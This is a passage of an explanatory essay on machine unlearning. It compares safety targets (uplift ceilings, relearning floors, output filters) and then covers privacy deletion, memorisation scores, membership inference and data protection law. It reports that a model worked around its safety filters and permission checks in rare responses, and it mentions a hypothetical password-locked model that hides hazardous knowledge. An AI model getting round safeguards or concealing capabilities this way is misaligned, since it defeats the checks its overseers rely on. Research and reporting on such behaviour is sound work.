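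Yu and colleagues' experiments matter to this developer even if the developer no longer aims to match a retrained model. A method that removes every wording of an unwanted answer from one model may remove only one wording from another that learned the same material in a different order. The developer therefore can't rely on published results for a method and has to test the model that people will use.

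## What could replace the retrained model as the target for safety?

A developer who can't afford to retrain a model still has to decide whether an unlearned version is safe enough to release. Suppose the developer tests two unlearned models, A and B, with four-option questions on a hazardous topic, where guessing scores 25%, and won't release any model that scores above 35%. The table uses invented figures and includes two reference models that a developer would rarely have.

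| Model (invented figures) | Score | Share of answers it knows | Matches the topic-level reference? | Within the 35% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 60% | No | No |
| Record-level reference | 66% | 55% | No | No |
| Topic-level reference | 45% | 27% | Yes, by definition | No |
| Unlearned model A | 45% | 27% | Yes | No |
| Unlearned model B | 26% | 1% | No | Yes |

The third column assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that knows 60% of the answers gets a quarter of the other 40% right by luck, so it scores 70%.

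Model A matches the model retrained without any document on the topic (the topic-level reference), so it passes retraining equivalence as far as this test can show, but it fails the safety ceiling by ten points. Model B passes the ceiling but is 19 points away from the topic-level reference. That reference also fails the ceiling, so even a perfect retraining run would not have produced a model that the company could release. A developer who used the record-level reference would aim for 66%, barely below the original model.

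B would score about 26% whether it had lost the knowledge or still had all of it and picked options at random whenever a question looked hazardous, so its score doesn't show which happened.

Developers and researchers already use three targets that don't require matching a retrained model. The first limits what a model can do or help people do, the second sets a minimum for the effort needed to restore removed knowledge, and the third relies on filters around the model to block dangerous answers.

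### A ceiling on ability or uplift

A ceiling on an ability applies whether a model learned an answer from the listed documents, found it in unlisted ones, or worked it out from harmless ones. It therefore covers the case where retraining equivalence fails because the retrained model itself has too much hazardous knowledge.

Large developers' safety frameworks set thresholds of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of the frameworks are concerned with a model that gives expert-level instruction to non-experts, significantly increases what they can do, and does so reliably enough to lead to a working weapon. None of these conditions depends on what was in the training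 data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how a company applies such thresholds. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

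Such thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than without it, and measuring it takes human volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

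Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all the volunteers. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the other group. People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

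A company with a ceiling would need to look at the top of that interval, because failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing that the difference is small. The trial can show that the models are below the ceiling if it is set at a tripling of success, but not if it is set at a doubling. The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%, only about 36% of the time.

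Uplift also varies widely with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work, but its size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in uplift between computer problems and laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions does. The AI models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA sequences.

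Uplift can also change while the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. As people get better at using these systems, uplift will rise, so a model that is under the ceiling this year could be over it next year. If the comparison group's tools improve, uplift will shrink even though the model is just as capable. Uplift also depends on the choice of volunteers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

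A model can exceed a ceiling on ability without exceeding a ceiling on uplift. Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little scientific training to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with a search engine and others with a then-unreleased language model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN fields, but it made a confirmed difference only in the radiological one. It would therefore have exceeded a ceiling on ability in every field but a ceiling on uplift in only one.

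A study's design can also affect its conclusion. One group in the same study wrote plans without the model on the first day and improved them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Gupta and colleagues add that existing studies are hard to compare because they differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which tasks they cover and how they score them. The company in the invented table has only a test score. Its 35% limit is a judgement about where danger begins, and neither of the trials with novices provides a way to convert a score into uplift.

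### A floor on the effort to bring the knowledge back

A low score would be more reassuring if the developer knew that nobody could easily raise it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, a question that nobody can answer from general knowledge alone. (It was 1948.) If the answer had been 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the information only if the weights afterwards would have been the same in both cases, apart from the ordinary randomness of training:

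I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A record-level reference can fail this condition. For example, the model retrained without the newspaper's three articles still gives the year the bridge opened. A topic-level reference passes because none of its training documents contained the answer. For facts that nobody can guess, Deeb and Roger's condition therefore requires roughly what the topic-level reference provides, but doesn't require training that model.

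Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from behaviour. They check whether a model that relearns some of the erased facts also regains others that it couldn't have guessed from the first ones. Any facts that come back this way must have been in the weights all along. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's final score on those other facts divided by the original model's score after the same treatment. The tests covered the dates of historical events, birthdays of invented people, general knowledge and a trimmed version of the WMDP questions. With settings that left the model's other abilities nearly intact, every method tested had a recovery rate of at least 88%, including the one that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

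The same check would help settle the doubt about model B. Suppose the original model scores 70%. If B rises from 26% to 63%, the recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%, so B's weights still held most of the answers. If B rises only to 27%, the rate is 39%. That is close to the minimum, because guessing alone scores 25% and so the rate can't fall much below 25/70, or 36%.

In the online essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that removal would help against both misuse and AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, since a system that knows no virology would struggle to threaten anyone with a virus. But he accepts that removal is limited because models can infer missing information or get it from the prompt, and he expects these limits to matter more as models improve. Removal also cannot stop people from misusing permitted knowledge, since a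 model that helps students with computer security exercises will be able to help some criminals.

Measures of effort can mislead. Deeb and Roger point out that slow relearning is weak evidence that a model has lost a topic unless testers can compare its speed with that of a model that never knew the topic. Some methods are also designed to make further training slow or difficult, so they can score well on this measure while the knowledge stays in the weights. Roger worries about a model that resists all further training but produces the dangerous material when someone enters a password. It would pass a check like his even though it still had the knowledge. The danger is theoretical so far because, by his account, researchers have found a way past every existing defence of this kind.

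Designers of unlearning methods now aim for robustness to relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests this by trying to make a seven-billion-parameter language model relearn WMDP's biology material. It reports that the model relearns the material easily after Negative Preference Optimization, whereas its own method prevents this. Its score is one minus the model's accuracy on the four-option questions, so higher is better, but this can reward a model that still recognises the right answers. A model that guesses at random gets 0.75, while one that answers only 5% of the questions correctly gets 0.95, and a model can hardly do that much worse than chance on a large test unless it recognises the right answers and avoids them.

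A reader of Roger's essay raised the opposite worry, that the check might be too strict. If a perfect tool removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be so well defined that a little further training would quickly fill it, and the check would count real removal as concealment. Roger replied that a gap this easy to fill would give little confidence that people couldn't extract the information. His reply is convincing for safety, because someone who wants the knowledge doesn't care whether it was hidden or quickly rebuilt.

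Deciding how high to set the floor is harder. A company might require that restoring a topic cost at least $10,000, but by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate, the filtered Deep Ignorance models would fall far short of that. If a model trained without the topic can't meet the floor, removal alone is unlikely to get an unlearned model there. A developer could instead require an unlearned model to relearn the topic as slowly as a model that never knew it, but this needs a retrained model for comparison.

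Recovery effort matters most when strangers can train the model further, because the developer has published its weights or sells further training as a service. It is of little use for judging a model like A, which already answers too many questions without further training. Barez and colleagues warn against relying on any small set of measures, since there are many ways to get knowledge out of a model, and a model that resists some of them may fail against others.

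### Filters around the model

A company can also leave the knowledge in the weights and stop it from reaching users. Bogen and colleagues describe filters, often models themselves, that check the user's prompt before the model sees it or the answer before the user does. They also describe standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, which they consider generally imprecise. With this target, a tester measures how often a dangerous request to the whole system gets a dangerous answer, whether the answer came from a listed document, from inference or from an article that the user pasted into the prompt. Filters can therefore cover the last two cases, which removal can't.

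They also let a company treat users differently, which no change to a single set of weights can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with filters that block risky work in fields such as biology and computer security, and offers Mythos to vetted people and organisations with some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but still released it, with safeguards. Here the ceiling applies to the product each customer can use, even though the weights exceed it. A company could release model A in the same way.

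Filters block some honest users' requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests to a system are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic says its computer security filters for Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses, because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

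A filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests can also be much weaker than it sounds, because people can try again. Someone who tried 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company may notice repeated attempts and close the account. But nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards of the time. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, which is encouraging, but Anthropic also sells the model.

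The model may also bypass its own safeguards. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. If a model lacked the hazardous knowledge, it would have no safeguards on that knowledge to bypass.

Filters protect a model only while it stays on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, others can run the model without the filters, and the main protection is then how hard it is to recover the hazardous knowledge. A developer could combine filters with unlearning, but Barez and colleagues caution that safety methods can interfere with one another and that using several together can add to the loss of performance.

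Bogen and colleagues add that no technical method can control what people do with an answer. A system that writes text, like a personal computer, can be used to commit fraud or to write a play. Filters that judge one answer at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining several harmless-looking answers, much as a person could deduce a removed family relationship from two permitted facts.

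### The retrained model as a yardstick

The best defence of the retrained model is that it shows how a model without the hazardous knowledge actually scores. Without it, the company in the table would probably assume that such a model scores 25%. The topic-level reference scored 45%, and the company should find out why before it trusts its ceiling. The test may reward a shortcut, such as choosing the longest option, as WMDP's biology questions did. A ceiling of 35% could then rule out a model that uses the shortcut but lacks the knowledge. The company can drop such questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and run the test again. If the reference falls to 27%, most of its lead over guessing came from shortcuts. If it stays at 45%, the model probably infers the answers from other material, and removing the documents isn't enough.

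B's 26% also looks suspicious next to the reference. B does much worse than a model that has never read about the topic, so it must have lost something besides the topic or learned to answer at random. B would have passed if judged by the ceiling alone.

Matching a retrained model also protects abilities that the retained data supports. Suppose the developer tests a harmless neighbouring subject, on which the original model scores 72%, the topic-level reference 68% and B 51%. B scores 21 points below the original, and by also comparing it with the reference, the developer can attribute four of those points to training without the documents and the other 17 to the unlearning method. Bogen and colleagues note that leaving facts out of the training data can itself change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated, and no one can predict how large this effect will be. A model retrained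 without the documents already includes the effect.

A developer can compare an unlearned model with a reference without requiring the two to match. For safety, it could require only that the model perform no better than the topic-level reference on the dangerous topic and no worse on everything else. B would then pass on the topic but fail on the neighbouring subject. A would also pass on the topic, so the company would still need its ceiling to stop A from being released without filters.

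Some alternatives to a retrained model need less compute, but they are also less informative. Barez and colleagues mention a score that compares an unlearned model with one whose weights are random. The random model has no hazardous knowledge, but it has no other knowledge either, so the comparison can't show which abilities should survive unlearning. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and retrain a large model, so a developer might train small reference models instead. Roger warns, however, that experiments on small models won't be perfectly informative.

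## Does a privacy deletion need equivalence when the record left no detectable trace?

A person who withdraws a record asks only for that record to be removed, so a model retrained without it is a more natural target here than it is for dangerous knowledge. But many of the records a large model trains on hardly change it. If retraining without a patient's photograph would produce a model that behaves almost exactly like the current one, a hospital could reasonably ask why it should change the weights at all.

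### Two patients

How much a record changes a model depends largely on how unusual the record is. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorization score that measures this for models that label examples. For example number i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[A(D) labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[A(D∖i) labels xᵢ as yᵢ]

Feldman's memorisation score for a training example is the chance that a model gets the example right after training on the full dataset, minus the chance that it does so after training on the same data without that example. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5.

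Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise skin conditions from patients' photographs. Two patients then withdraw theirs, one showing a common rash and the other a rare one.

| Photograph | Right with the photograph in training | Right without it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rash | 92% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Rare rash | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |

Retraining a model without one photograph of a common rash would barely affect its answer, because it learned what the rash looks like from thousands of similar pictures. But if the model can recognise a rare rash only because it trained on one particular photograph, retraining without that photograph would remove the ability.

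Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, point out that for records like the first, the original model already makes much the same predictions as a retrained one, so unlearning is unnecessary or trivial. Triantafillou and colleagues agree that if every example in a forget set has a very low score, the right way to undo their effect is to leave the model unchanged.

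A privacy deletion still needs equivalence to retraining when the record left no detectable trace, but an unlearning procedure that returns the original model unchanged can satisfy the classical definition if the original and retrained models are close enough. For the common rash, 8% of original models and 10% of retrained ones give the wrong label. The ratio is 1.25, so ε must be at least 0.22 when δ is zero. For the rare rash, the original models are 18 times as likely as the retrained ones to give the right label, so ε must be at least 2.9. These are minimum values because the definition covers everything an observer could measure about a model, not only the label.

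Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They built a forget set from the 1,000 pictures with the lowest scores, the 1,000 closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. They then measured how closely each unlearned model matched a retrained one in accuracy on the forget set, the retained data and new pictures, with 1 as a perfect match. The best single method, applied to all 3,000 pictures, reached 0.849. They reached 0.965 by doing nothing about the low-scoring pictures, training further on the retained data for the middle group, and using a method called SalUn on the high-scoring ones.

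SalUn trains the model to give the forget set random labels. On pictures with low scores, it made the model less accurate than a retrained one, which would still label most of them correctly, so leaving the model unchanged came closer to the target. On CIFAR-100, however, which has a hundred kinds of object, applying another unlearning method to all three groups gave the best results.

Leaving the weights alone can also protect the patient by letting the hospital delete the photograph on the day of the request. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* separates the risk of storing a record, which a thief or a curious employee might open, from the additional risk of training a model on it. Most unlearning methods need the record itself, and organisations often process deletion requests in batches, so a record can stay on file for months after its owner asks for its removal.

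### A limit set before training

The hospital doesn't have to measure each record's effect if it limits the effect in advance with differential privacy. In the usual method for neural networks, the developer caps how far any one example can move the weights at each training step and adds random noise. This guarantee has the same form as the classical definition of unlearning, with the original model in place of the unlearned one and a single record as the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore note that a model trained this way needs no further change to meet the requirement for deleting one record.

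The guarantee limits what anybody can learn about whether a patient was in the data. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a photograph was or wasn't in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 1. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, anything the observer sees in the model is at most e^1, or about 2.72, times as likely in one case as in the other. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73%.

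The protection weakens when several people withdraw. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that with δ at zero, the standard bound for k records is kε. For ten records and an ε of 1, the odds can rise to e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The table shows the highest certainty an observer can reach when starting at 50% and knowing that the training data contained either all of the records or none of them.

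| Records withdrawn together | Highest certainty, ε = 1 | Highest certainty, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% |

These are upper bounds, and a real observer may learn much less than they allow. But a hospital that promised its patients an ε of 1 can't cite that promise as a reason to ignore ten related deletion requests. To give ten people as a group the protection that one person has at an ε of 1, it would have to train with an ε of 0.1, which takes much more noise.

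The noise lowers accuracy, mainly on unusual cases. At an ε of 1 and a δ of 0, no memorization score can exceed about 0.46, so the model could not learn the rare rash from a single photograph as well as it does in the example. Feldman cites work from 2017 in which models trained with differential privacy classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 82.7% with differential privacy and 92.8% without it.

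His explanation is that real data include many types with only one or a few examples, and a model can't predict which of them will appear again. In his mathematical model, with 50,000 examples and type frequencies that follow a common pattern, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't memorise them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible. Differential privacy therefore protects the patient with the rare rash partly by making the model less useful to the next patient who has it.

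A developer also has to make this choice before training. A company that trained its model in the ordinary way, as most examples in this field assume, has no such guarantee and needs other evidence that a record left no trace.

### How many records leave a trace?

Feldman's formula compares models trained with and without each example, which makes it impractical to apply directly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that doing so accurately for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 were trained on any given picture and about 1,200 were not, so the same models gave an estimate for every picture.

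About 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures (36%) scored above 0.25. Few handwritten digits had high scores, which Feldman and Zhang attribute to there being many examples of each digit and little variety among them. Pictures with scores near zero looked typical of their kind, while those near one were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

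The argument for doing nothing therefore applies to most of the records in these collections, but a large minority clearly affect the model. Zhao and colleagues write that the vast majority of examples have low scores, which is true of some datasets but overstated for others. The share of low-scoring examples depends on how many similar examples each one has. A hospital with 10,000 photographs of each condition could leave its model unchanged after most deletion requests, but a clinic for rare diseases probably couldn't.

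The memorised examples also affect how well the model works for other people. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised 32% of ImageNet, accuracy on new pictures fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed a random 32%. They also found 1,641 pairs in which one training picture clearly improved the model's answer on one new picture of the same kind.

This exposes a gap in the score, which measures only a record's effect on the model's answer about that same record. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish this effect from cross-influence, the effect that training on one example has on the answer about another. They conclude that the model can be left unchanged only if both effects are small. For example, a model might correctly label a photograph of the common rash in an unusual place, such as the scalp, without training on it, but training on it could still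 help the model label a few other photographs of scalps.

### Can anyone detect a record in a language model?

Language models write text instead of choosing a label, so most of the evidence about them comes from membership inference. The strongest attacks require training many reference models, some with the document and some without it. The attacker records how well each group predicts the document and checks which group the target model resembles.

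Training even one large language model is expensive, so researchers had mostly tried weaker attacks that don't require training one, and these often did no better than guessing. Some researchers had reported better results by comparing old documents, which a model had probably trained on, with documents written after its training ended. But old and new documents differ in other ways, so these tests may only detect a document's age.

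Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong version of the attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, drawing each training set at random from a collection twice its size, and attacked each target model using 128 reference models. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

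| Weights in the model | AUC after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat random guessing at every model size, but it would still pick the wrong document at least 30% of the time when asked which of two documents came from the training data. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack, which Hayes and colleagues had expected because they increased the training data in proportion to the number of weights. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

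Repetition made a bigger difference. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its training data. The same design had an AUC of 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which kept the amount of text processed the same. A company that repeats some sources during training, or fails to remove duplicates, may therefore expose those documents more. Documents that came late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

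These results support the case for leaving a language model unchanged after a typical request, but the models tested are all much smaller than commercial ones, and the attack's uneven success makes it hard to extrapolate to them. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attack detects a document and how easily someone can get the model to reproduce training text, so a company has to test separately whether a model might repeat a patient's letter.

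*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's power. The attack loses much of its advantage when developers use standard techniques against overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples much better than new ones. It is also less reliable when few of the candidate records were in the training data.

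Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of the records that were in the data and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 records and half of them were in the data, it flags 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 91% of the flagged records were in the data. If only 100 were in the data, it flags 10 correctly and 99 wrongly, so only 9% of the flagged records were in the data.

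### The people an average leaves out

An AUC summarizes a whole collection of records, so it can hide memorization of the one record a person wants deleted. If 990 patients have a memorization score of 0.02 and 10 have a score of 0.85, the average is 0.028. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that its model had memorized almost nothing, which is false for the 10 patients with high scores.

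Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compared attacks that apply one rule to every record with attacks that use a separate rule for each, and showed how much the difference matters for models that have been through unlearning. Suppose a model is 99% confident about the common rash whether or not it trained on the photograph. For the rare rash, it is 40% confident if it never trained on the photograph and 70% confident after an unlearning method has tried to remove it. An attacker who calls everything above 95% a training example gets the first patient right only by luck and misses the second. An attacker who knows that models that never trained on the second photograph are usually around 40% confident will strongly suspect that this one did.

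In tests on an image classifier and on PaLM 2, a Google language model, the attacks with separate rules were much stronger. Unlearned models that had looked private under the usual tests were easy to tell from retrained ones. Exposure varied widely between examples, and several methods made some examples in the forget set harder to detect and others easier. With two leading methods, more than half of the training examples outside the forget set became more exposed, so an attempted deletion can itself cause a leak.

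This is partly because a model forgets different examples at different speeds. If a developer stops unlearning when the average example looks forgotten, some examples are still detectable and others have been unlearned too much. Hayes and colleagues tried choosing a separate stopping point for each example, but it didn't improve protection.

This finding strengthens the case for leaving the model alone when a record has little effect, since a clumsy deletion could make things worse for that person and others. But it also weakens the evidence that a record has little effect. The membership test that Zhao and colleagues used to confirm their results applied one rule to every picture, so it is the kind of attack that Hayes and colleagues found too weak.

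### Finding out which records are safe

A hospital could answer the objection about averages by scoring every record for memorisation and leaving the model unchanged only when the record to be deleted has a low score. The first obstacle is the amount of computation. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models to estimate their scores. Their shortcut, which retrained only the last layer of the network, found 38 memorised examples, compared with 18,099 for the full method. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a substitute that is based on the model's confidence and needs less computation. It ranked examples similarly to the memorisation score and gave comparable results when used to divide the forget set, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

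To find out whether the photograph affected the model, the hospital would have to keep it and train hundreds of new models on it after the patient had asked the hospital to stop using it. The hospital would do better to calculate the scores during the original training, before anybody withdraws.

Attacks are an even less reliable way to decide whose records are safe. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the small set of records the attack flags under strict settings changes from one run to the next. The ranking of records from most to least exposed is more stable, so a company can use the attack to identify roughly which records are most exposed. But a company that ran it once and treated everyone it didn't flag as safe would probably miss some people whom the next run would flag. Memorization scores are steadier, and Feldman and Zhang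 found that they agree closely between independent runs and between different network designs.

Even an accurate score can mislead when records resemble each other. Suppose two patients have the same rare rash. The model recognises it 90% of the time after training on photographs of both patients, 88% after training on one, and 5% after training on neither. Each photograph scores only 0.02 because the model can learn the rash from the other. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about near-copies, which get low scores even if the model has memorised them both.

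If both patients withdraw, the hospital could look up each score, find 0.02 twice and do nothing. But a model retrained without either photograph would recognise the rash 5% of the time, while the hospital's model still does so 90% of the time. Removing both photographs has a much larger effect than the 0.04 the two scores add up to. The hospital can avoid this mistake only by comparing its model with one trained without everybody who has withdrawn so far, and it must repeat that comparison after each request.

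The argument for doing nothing fails when enough people withdraw. Suppose all 100,000 of the hospital's patients withdraw one after another, and each has a score close to zero because so many others are similar. The hospital can truthfully tell each patient that her record made no measurable difference, yet it ends up using a model built entirely from withdrawn records, when a retrained model would have learned nothing about skin. Any company that relies on this argument therefore needs a limit on how many withdrawals it will accept before it retrains. Differential privacy offers a principled way to set this limit, because its bound on the records' combined influence grows with every record withdrawn.

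A later test may also find what today's tests miss, as has already happened with language models. Attacks without reference models often did no better than guessing, so a company relying on them might have concluded that its model held no sign of any particular document. Hayes and colleagues then used a stronger attack and found a signal in models of every size they tried. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can wait for a better method, and a company can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

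Failing to find a trace is much weaker evidence than a proof that any trace must be small. Differential privacy's guarantee holds against every possible test, including tests not yet invented, if the developer implemented it correctly and chose a small enough ε. Without that guarantee, a company can say only that it found no trace using certain methods on a certain date.

### What is deletion for?

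All of these tests are based on the assumption that deletion is meant to prevent other people from learning something about the patient, but some people withdraw for a different reason. A volunteer who leaves the UK Biobank may not mind if someone finds out that she took part, but may no longer want companies to use her medical history. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction. If the problem is that a person didn't consent to the use of her data, blocking certain outputs may not be a relevant remedy. But she may have no complaint if the model can still infer things about her from records that other people agreed to share.

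This patient objects that the hospital used her photograph to build its model and still uses the model, and a memorization score of 0.02 doesn't address that objection. The hospital can reply that a model trained without her photograph would be practically the same, so it gains nothing from having used hers. That is true of her photograph alone but not of all 100,000 together, and a rule about consent has to work for all of the patients. If the hospital could ignore every withdrawal that made no difference by itself, only patients with rare conditions would have the right to withdraw.

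Retraining gives her a model that the hospital made without her data, which matters to her even if it gives the same answers as the original. Thudi and colleagues' argument that unlearning is a claim about a procedure fits this purpose well, because she wants to know what the hospital did with her photograph. An approximate method with a small ε fits it less well, because it starts from a model trained on her data and then makes the result hard to distinguish from one trained without it.

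Honoring withdrawn consent also has practical limits. Retraining a large model each time someone withdraws would be very expensive for its users, and nobody could measure the benefit. A hospital could reasonably offer to delete the stored photograph at once, leave it out of all future training, and retire the present model by a fixed date. This treats withdrawal as a decision about future use, whether or not anyone can find a trace of the photograph in the model.

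### What data protection law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation is closer to the patient's reasoning than to the hospital's. A person can ask a company to erase her personal data when, for example, she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, when the company no longer needs it, or when the company processed her data unlawfully. None of these grounds requires her to show that the data caused harm or left a trace. The right to erasure has exceptions, including some for research and for the public interest.

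This clearly covers the photograph in the hospital's files. Whether it also covers the model is unsettled, but Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a company to erase a whole model because one person asked, since the model also depends on the data of thousands of others. They also report that some people think differential privacy protects a person well enough that her record can stay in the training data and no unlearning is needed.

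In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed part of this dispute in Opinion 28/2024. Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, and the board advised authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it is. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The board listed membership inference among the attacks to test.

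The hospital's argument therefore has some legal support, because evidence that a model reveals nothing about the people in its training data can help to place the model outside the law's scope. But the board's test covers the whole model, so a low average risk would not be enough. The hospital would have to show that both the patient with the rare rash and the patient with the common one are safe. An AUC of 0.55 looks close to insignificant and one of 0.74 does not, but the opinion sets no threshold. The board also noted that an authority may, if proportionate, order a company that developed a model with unlawfully processed data to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model.

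A 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court points to a different remedy. According to Bogen and colleagues, the court held that when a person has the right to have links removed from searches for her name, Google must remove them from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not from every version worldwide. Google also had to use measures that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links through such a search. It didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage.

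In machine learning terms, the court asked for suppression. A company could do the same by filtering a person's details out of a model's answers, which Bogen and colleagues think is the closest match to the right to be forgotten as the court applied it. The comparison is limited because the ruling covered links that a search engine displays, not data that a company used to build a product. The hospital would also have to keep a patient's name to stop the model from mentioning it.

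Other laws set deadlines that retraining could hardly meet. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Some laws make exceptions when deletion would take disproportionate effort. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and they think perfect guarantees may be an unnecessary burden in some areas of law. They warn that even finding the data is hard. If a person asks a company to remove all pictures of her, the company has to decide whether this includes family photographs and pictures with her in the background.

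## Does matching a retrained model protect the people in the data?

A company can retrain its model from scratch after every deletion request and still expose people in its data. Retraining equivalence protects against membership inference only when one model is viewed on its own. In practice, people may see several versions, and people in the data may decide whether to withdraw after seeing what an earlier version reveals.

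### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

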